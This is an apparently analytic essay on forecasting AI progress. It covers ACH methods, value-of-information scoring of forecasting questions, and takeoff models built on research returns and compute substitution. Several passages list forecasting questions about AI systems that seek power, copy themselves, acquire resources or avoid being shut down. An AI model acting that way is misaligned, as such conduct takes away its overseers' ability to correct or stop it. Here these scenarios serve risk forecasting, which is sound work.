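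The claim about transparency has a problem too. In the tribe experiment, only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that matched their own revised matrix, so the matrix did not explain the conclusions of the other nine. Heuer advises analysts who disagree with their matrix to find the missing factor and add it, which these nine evidently hadn't done.

### Which steps to keep

The evidence is strongest for rating each indicator reading under every scenario before drawing a conclusion. People who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were far better than the control group at judging the usefulness of evidence, the skill most needed for choosing AI indicators. But the matrix cells should contain probabilities, because "consistent" can mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain.

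Step 5 should be dropped in favour of Edwards's division of labour, which fits the results better. People estimate the likelihoods, and a computer combines them with the starting probabilities. A spreadsheet will always include the starting probabilities, which 22 of the 25 ACH users neglected, but it will count correlated readings twice unless someone specifies how they are related.

Simple arithmetic also improves the probabilities people give directly. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging only three analysts' answers produced much of that gain. Part of the improvement is statistical, since averaging random answers reduced their error to a similar degree. But averaging more analysts' answers also made the ranking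 of the tribes more accurate, which did not happen with random answers.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 take little effort, and the trials give no reason to drop them, provided that analysts keep any indicator whose absence would be informative. The sensitivity check in step 6 is also worth keeping because few people do it unprompted, although nobody has shown that it makes conclusions more accurate.

Step 8 should be stricter and require analysts to write down each indicator's probability under every scenario. This would show them whether they had listed only signs that they were right. ACH users in the tribe experiment named 68 future indicators. Of these, 22 could have confirmed their conclusion, 19 could have counted against it, and 27 could have done either.

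## Can forecasters identify the questions that would change their minds?

Someone who writes down which observations would change her mind can also write down how much each would change it. Suppose she cares about a distant outcome, U, and considers a yes-or-no question about a nearer event. She states her probability of U today, after a "yes", and after a "no".

### Scoring a question by its expected update

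The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, scores questions by their value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(yes) × KL(P(U|yes), P(U)) + P(no) × KL(P(U|no), P(U))

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far a probability has moved from q to p. The formula averages the two possible movements and gives the same number as the expected information calculated from likelihoods. FRI then divides this number by the most information a forecaster could gain, which is the amount she would learn by finding out whether U happens. Without this step, people who are already nearly certain would always get low scores.

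*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives two examples in which U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The first four rows contain the paper's probabilities, and the rest are calculated from them using the formula.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
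| Chance of catastrophe after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.042 bits | 0.008 bits |
| Most the forecaster could learn | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 5% | 9% |

A "yes" would cut the concerned forecaster's estimate by three quarters and more than triple the sceptic's. But learning the answer is expected to remove less than a tenth of either person's uncertainty.

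### Questions from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, on the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Interviewers asked each person for an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate. They then asked the person to suppose that the event had happened and to name a further event by a later date. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with an updated probability of extinction at each step.

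The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick ratings, which helped narrow the list, and then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They rated 13 interview questions and ten popular questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, although one superforecaster skipped some. Eleven experts each rated a few of the questions. The next table gives average scores as a share of the maximum. An "aligned" AI system is one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend.

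| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the world's response hardly reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
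| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (best website question) | 2027 | 0.3% | not asked |

Among questions with deadlines around 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

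The earliest of the 23 deadlines is June 2027, but some questions could be answered sooner. A large enough lockout would immediately produce a "yes", while a "no" has to wait until 2030. For the revenue question, a "no" could come early, after a single two-year period without a doubling, while a "yes" has to wait. Anyone who scores the forecasts early will therefore see an unrepresentative selection of answers.

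### How solid is the ninefold advantage?

The comparison gives the interview questions an advantage, because most of them had passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. Two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best website questions. The study therefore supports interviews followed by filtering, but doesn't show that a typical interview question beats a popular one.

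A single answer also accounts for much of the lockout question's high score. One superforecaster gave the lockout a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would fall to roughly sixfold.

The same answer implies, perhaps without the forecaster noticing, that half of the futures in which AI causes extinction by 2100 would have to include a large lockout by 2030. A 0.5% chance of a lockout multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction after one is 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total probability of extinction. FRI's survey checked for contradictions, but it would have flagged this answer only if the share had exceeded 100%. A simple safeguard is to also ask how likely it is that the event came first, given that the outcome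 happens. This is the likelihood that Edwards wanted people to estimate.

The ranking of the questions is also uncertain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions' average scores within either group. Only four to six experts rated each question, and most of the experts interviewed already put the risk of extinction above 10%.

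People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. The absence of capable, aligned AI by 2070 would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average, but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that there would be no highly capable AI at all. Asking about capability and alignment separately would remove the ambiguity.

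Scores for separate questions can't just be multiplied. On average, the superforecasters said that four of the top events would raise their estimates by factors of 13, 1.9, 23 and 2.4, which multiply to about 1,400. When they considered all four events together, their combined estimate rose by a factor of only 10.7. The difference is partly due to a few extreme answers that inflate the separate averages, but the events also provide overlapping evidence.

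### Looking for questions that would settle a disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would move them. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and summarised each other's views in paired video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change the participants' estimates. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and selected the most promising for forecasts of about an hour.

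A second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether learning the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. It compares their present disagreement with their expected disagreement after a "yes" or a "no", weighting the two answers by a compromise between their estimates of the chance of a "yes". A negative score means that they would probably disagree more after learning the answer.

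One of the strongest near-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only slightly, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

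Such gaps are hard to close for a mathematical reason. A person's probability today is already the average of the probabilities she expects to have after each answer, so she can't expect to move in a particular direction. If two people agree on the chance of a "yes", and neither answer would reverse which of them is more worried, the expected gap between them in percentage points stays the same. The expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about that chance.

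Suppose a concerned person thinks a "yes" is 60% likely, and would move their forecast of the disputed outcome from 25% to 30% after a "yes" or to 17.5% after a "no". A sceptic thinks a "yes" is 20% likely, and would move from 0.3% to 1.1% or 0.1%. If both adopt a compromise chance of 38% for a "yes", the expected gap between their forecasts falls from 24.7 points to 21.8. Nearly all of the change comes from the concerned person, because even tripling the sceptic's forecast would narrow the gap by less than one point. Good cruxes are therefore questions on which the two sides predict different answers. The *AI 2027* team and its critics looked for such questions but did not find any.

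The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. Answering one group's questions would often not change the other group's minds. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that a highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be a sensible guide for an individual, since respected colleagues might have seen new evidence. But it is a poor indicator to track because it doesn't identify that evidence, and a group whose members all wait for one another may never change its view.

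### Do people update as they said they would?

Forecasters' stated updates are useful only if they resemble the updates they would really make, so forecasters should at least state the same update when asked twice. Most of the superforecasters in the interview study had given one-minute ratings about two months before their longer ones. For the 2030 questions, the two sets of ratings had almost no correlation (0.03). Nobody in the quick round thought the revenue question was informative at all, but it came second in the main survey. The forecaster responsible for the lockout question's high score rated it at 1.8% of the maximum in the quick round and 25% in the main survey, although its wording had not changed. Longer thought may have improved the later ratings, but anyone relying on a quick survey would have chosen different indicators.

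For the later questions, the overall correlation was 0.99, but this mostly reflects the two highest-scoring questions. For the others it was between 0.1 and 0.4.

Forecasters also changed their minds for reasons that weren't in the tree. Between July 2023 and the following spring, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group had expected a change that large, on average, from only two of the 15 questions in the main ratings. McCaslin and colleagues think the change may have come from events in the intervening months or from thinking through combinations of events.

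Something similar happened in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as a reason, but the group's highest-ranked cruxes mostly concerned alignment. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention after the release of GPT-4 had made a slowdown seem more likely. The mismatch between reasons and cruxes is only suggestive, because participants were still developing their questions when they changed their estimates.

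Wording can even reverse the direction of an update, because it can draw attention either to the danger an event reveals or to the response it provokes. Experts in the interview study said that a lockout would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. A reader objected that a lockout might alarm governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the concerned group in the collaboration, which included many of the same experts, had expected a series of escalating accidents to have that effect.

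McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and propose surveying their participants again when the 2030 questions resolve. A fair test would ask people for new probabilities before showing them their old ones. It would also need to separate the effect of a question's answer from the effect of other events since the first survey. One way is to check whether people who predicted large updates changed their probabilities more than people who predicted small ones. Questions with deadlines a few months away would give results much sooner, and analysts could use them to learn whose predicted updates to trust.

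### From extinction risk to the pace of progress

FRI's rankings don't apply directly to the three AI futures, because a question can be informative about extinction but not about the speed of progress. Both groups in the collaboration thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median year for AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So a capability measure could be a weak crux for extinction and still help distinguish a takeoff from a plateau.

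The interview method transfers easily to rival scenarios. An interviewer could ask for the probabilities of takeoff, compute-bound progress and a plateau instead of a single probability of extinction, and the same formula would work with three numbers. In the earlier worked example, faster efficiency gains with flat experimental compute would score about 14% of the maximum, and the hard benchmark about 3%. The first figure is far above the average score superforecasters gave any real question. The outcomes being forecast differ too much to compare these scores directly, but the example's invented likelihoods may be more decisive than the ones real forecasters would give.

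## Which measurements matter most in models of AI takeoff?

Likelihoods for AI indicators can come from forecasters' judgements or from mathematical models of AI progress. A modeller writes equations for how research effort, computing hardware and AI ability affect one another, then uses them to work out which indicator readings each scenario would produce.

### From a model to a ranking of indicators

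The procedure is the same for any model:

1. Choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, and decide how probable each part of the range is.
2. Draw one value for each quantity at random, run the model, and record which scenario results and what each indicator would read.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the runs by scenario.
4. Compare each indicator's readings across the sorted runs. If a reading occurs in 35% of the takeoff runs and 6% of the others, its likelihood ratio is about 6.
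5. Rank the indicators by how well they separate the groups, for example by expected information.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 200,000 such draws to find which measurements would help most in determining whether a software-driven takeoff is possible.

The procedure replaces judgements about individual indicators with judgements about equations and ranges, which are easier for other people to check but not necessarily more accurate. If the modeller chooses too narrow a range for a quantity, measuring it will look pointless, and a quantity that isn't in the model can't appear in the ranking.

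### Why returns to research must exceed 1

Many models of takeoff depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the critical value of r with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same hardware can run two researchers. Later progress depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. The values of r in this table are calculated from those numbers of papers.

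| | Progress fades | Progress is steady | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

The workforce doubles each time efficiency does, so progress speeds up only if the work needed for the next doubling grows less than twofold, which means r is above 1. In the takeoff column, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible. As software approaches its physical limits, r has to fall below 1.

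Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold from an equation that economists use for innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, or λ divided by β, exceeds 1.

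Anyone watching for a takeoff should compare the lengths of successive software doublings, because progress after automation could be rapid even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

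### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because the same relationship should hold for human labour. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, or fit a statistical model to both. Tadepalli compares results from Ho and Whitfill (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024), while Eth and Davidson give only ranges.

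| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with hardware held constant | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

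Most central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. Of the other two, Eth and Davidson's range for AI software in general starts at 1, and Ho and Whitfill's range for language models starts just above 1.

These estimates use data from a period when the stock of hardware kept growing, so r may be lower when hardware is fixed. Eth and Davidson lower their range by roughly half for this reason, which moves part of it below the threshold.

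The estimates could also be too low because, as Chan and colleagues point out, most of them ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which could distort r in either direction. The estimates also concern training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency.

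### The value of one capability point

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption of full automation with a condition that someone could test today. It involves three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three is above 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year.
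- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 on their scale, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is the increase in effective research effort that comes from one more ECI point. Almost no data exist on it.

The third number must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, hence the 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet that threshold. The rough estimate, based on what Anthropic's engineers reported, is 9% per point, which is well below that.

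The comparison depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year for the main training of the largest models, and another of tenfold growth a year for all the methods used to develop a model. In their formula, the first would raise the threshold to about 18% per point, and the second would lower it to about 7%, so that a gain of 9% would be enough. Even a perfect measurement of the engineers' productivity would therefore not settle the question without a better figure for efficiency.

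Company budgets provide a second way to estimate the response of research effort. If companies divide their spending sensibly, the response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by an exponent. The exponent measures how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model, and estimates from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would reach the threshold by spending about half of its research budget on running AI researchers, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

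No company has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the starting point is unknown, so the growth doesn't show how close the share is to half. The figure also covers only research compute, not the whole research budget.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects that a single measure of research labour implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that strong results on some can only partly make up for weak results on others.

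In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The number of human researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed, and a takeoff happens only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would limit research output. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise that output at most about sixfold. If only capability improved, AI could do more kinds of work, but the same compute would be spread across all of them, so the automated workforce would not grow.

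The two conditions are:

r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

The first is the familiar threshold for r, applied mainly to inference efficiency. The second is more complicated because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so nobody can count how many AI has taken over. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On his baseline figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. He counts only the horizon growth that comes from better software, because compute doesn't grow in a software-driven takeoff.

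The next table lists the six inputs. Growth rates are in logarithmic units per year, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold growth a year, 0.86 about 2.4-fold and 1.93 about 6.9-fold.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research input (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Rate at which longer tasks become rarer (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
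| Ease of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

With the baseline values, r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45, so a takeoff occurs, but only just. Both conditions hold in 49% of the random draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise probability.

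### What a measurement of efficiency growth would settle

The last column of the table measures uncertainty by variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a takeoff. Variance is highest when p is 50%, so at 49% it is near its maximum. Learning the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of this variance on average, leaving about as much as when p is 16% or 84%.

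Tadepalli also reports how often a takeoff occurs at different rates of efficiency growth. It occurs in 0% of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. From these shares and the overall figure of 49%, we can work out how 1,000 typical draws would divide:

| Efficiency growth | Takeoff | No takeoff | Likelihood ratio for takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
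| Slowest fifth | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Middle three fifths | 320 | 280 | 1.2 |
| Fastest fifth | 170 | 30 | 5.9 |
| All draws | 490 | 510 | |

The fastest fifth contains 170 of the 490 takeoffs, or 35%, but only 30 of the 510 other draws, or 6%. Dividing the unrounded shares gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.9. A reading in this fifth would raise a 30% initial probability of takeoff, as in the earlier worked example, to about 72%.

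Tadepalli's distribution also gives the thresholds that a signpost needs. The fastest fifth begins at growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and the slowest fifth ends at about 1.9-fold. Learning only whether the true rate is in the fastest fifth, the slowest fifth or the range between them would provide about 0.28 bits of information. That is more than the 0.21 bits from the better indicator in the worked example, although here the question is only whether there will be a takeoff.

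The 0% doesn't prove that slow efficiency growth rules out a takeoff. Efficiency growth in the slowest fifth of draws is below 0.66, and the lowest growth of research input that Tadepalli allows is 0.64, so the first condition can hardly ever be true there. If research input were growing more slowly than he assumes, some of those draws would become takeoffs.

Unfortunately, nobody can yet say which group the true rate belongs to. Tadepalli combines four estimates:

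- The compute needed to run a model with a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen 3.2-fold a year (a rate of 1.17). This comes from the prices of freely downloadable models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and has half of the total weight.
- The compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (0.99).
- The compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months (0.92).
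- Improvements that work equally well at any scale of training added up to only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023 (0.09).

The first estimate alone would put r_E at 1.36, and the last alone would put it at 0.10. They differ so much partly because they measure different things. The last excludes methods that help mainly in large training runs, and those methods account for most of the historical gains. The first is closest to the quantity used in the takeoff model, but it covers only a small number of AI models between April 2024 and November 2025.

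To use the thresholds above, an observer would therefore have to settle on one definition of efficiency and keep to it.

### Why time-horizon growth scores zero

Learning the growth rate of METR's time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty, even though the horizon is one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. One reason is that Tadepalli gives the growth rate a narrow range. He uses the trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubled every 131 days, and takes the range from METR's margin of error. The top of the range is only 1.5 times the bottom, compared with nearly five times for efficiency growth.

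The other reason is that the capability condition is met by a wide margin. With the other inputs at their baselines, r_C stays between 2.8 and 4.2 across the range of horizon growth. It would fall to 1 only if the doubling time lengthened to about 15 months. Even at METR's average since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, r_C would be about 2.3.

A score of zero therefore means that small differences in the recent trend don't matter. Even in this model, a lengthening of the doubling time to 15 months would be strong evidence against a takeoff. The ranking leaves out this possibility because it is almost impossible under the range of 1.57 to 2.36. A plateau would produce this kind of slowdown, so an analyst who stopped following the time horizon because of its score would lose a good way of detecting one.

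The inputs with scores of 1 or 2% also matter more than they seem to, because their effects can combine. If either k or σ takes its lowest value and everything else stays at its baseline, r_C is still about 1.4. If both do, r_C falls to about 0.5 and a takeoff becomes impossible. Learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove 24% of the uncertainty, whereas their separate scores add up to only 16%. Ranking measurements one at a time can therefore undervalue a set of them.

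### Experimental compute is missing

In Tadepalli's model, AI researchers need compute to run but not to test their ideas, so the model can't represent a company with millions of automated researchers and too few machines for their experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges this omission and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His "takeoff" draws may therefore include futures in which a shortage of compute would limit progress.

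This weakens the likelihood ratio of 5.9. Suppose a shortage of experimental compute would prevent half of the takeoffs in the model, regardless of how fast efficiency grew. Of 1,000 draws, 245 would then be takeoffs, including 85 in the fastest fifth. The other 755 would include 115 in the fastest fifth. The ratio would fall to 2.3 because fast efficiency growth would be more common in futures without a takeoff.

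Experimental compute does affect one of Tadepalli's ranges. If it counts as a research input alongside staff, total research input has been growing at about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and he uses 1.15 as the top of the range. Dividing the baseline efficiency growth by 1.15 gives an r_E of 0.8, which is too low for a takeoff. The baseline result therefore depends on what counts as research input, as well as on how fast efficiency improves. The takeoff and compute-bound scenarios differ mainly in how far research labour can replace experimental compute.

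### Timing in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts with its own simulation, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. First, AI automates the coding in AI research. Second, it overtakes the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Third, automated research leads to superintelligence, at a speed that depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

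The group anchors its forecasts to three kinds of present-day data. The trend in METR's time horizon helps date the end of the first stage. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, shows how much AI already contributes. Revenue helps check whether good test results carry over to work customers will pay for.

Time-horizon growth matters far more here than in Tadepalli's model, because the question is now when a takeoff would start rather than whether it can sustain itself. Suppose AI could take over all coding once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Getting there from 12 hours would take about 7.4 doublings, or 2.7 years at one doubling every 131 days and four years at one every 196 days. Tadepalli's model produces a takeoff at either rate if the other inputs have their baseline values.

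The required horizon is also uncertain, and no trend shows what it is. If AI needed a horizon of 20,000 hours instead, the faster trend would take another 1.2 years to reach it, nearly as long as the difference between the two trends. Measuring coding uplift can help. If uplift stayed low while the horizon passed several hundred hours, then probably either the required horizon would be longer than forecasters had thought or the test tasks would be a poor guide to real work.

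The two models also differ on research taste. Tadepalli treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain on that task. He notes that this leaves out a takeoff driven by superhuman taste, which is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Better taste could also ease a shortage of experimental compute, because a company that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them.

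Some data on taste already exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which AI and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This measure can't go above 100%, so it will stop being informative if AI becomes much better than people. A more lasting measure would be how much less experimental compute a team needs when AI chooses its experiments than when people do.

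## What separates software-driven takeoff from compute-bound progress?

More or better researchers can save compute by planning experiments carefully, stopping failing ones early and learning from smaller ones. If these savings can keep growing, a company can speed up its research without buying more machines, which a software-driven takeoff requires. Progress stays compute-bound if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

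### How fixed compute caps progress

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human and AI) and γ is the weight of compute. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

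With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K+L). If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. Ten times the labour on the same machines raises F to 20/11, or about 1.8. A thousand times the labour raises it to just under 2, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of σ.

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
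|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is below 1, a takeoff is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. That threshold is 2 with equal weights. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute's weight is about two thirds, which would raise the threshold to 3, above the central value of any published estimate.

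The rows for small increases in labour look much the same whatever σ is, and the differences become large only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more. Early speed-ups from AI are therefore weak evidence of which future is under way.

### One history, two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so a company that could replace labour with compute should have bought far more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

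Another version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Larger models may need larger tests, so Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

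The same purchases can be consistent with both answers. For example, suppose wages stay level, the price of compute falls by three quarters, staff numbers double, and research compute and training compute both grow 32-fold.

- **Counting compute:** labour has become four times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee has risen 16-fold. Since 4² is 16, σ is 2.
- **Counting experiments:** a near-frontier experiment uses 32 times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs eight times as much. Experiments per employee have halved. Since 8^(1/3) is 2, σ is 1/3.

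Staff, research compute and training runs grew together, so we can't tell from the record what would have happened if only one had grown.

The version that counts experiments has statistical support, because accounting for training compute completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But this version also depends most on guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant across companies and years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research compute differently, but such a large gap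 shows that outsiders know little about how OpenAI divides its compute.

The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is fragile too. The estimated elasticity of substitution falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. The study is therefore weak evidence for either scenario.

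### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Sceptics of a takeoff often use values of σ estimated in other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, and at that value unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about sixfold. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this ceiling is implausibly low for AI research.

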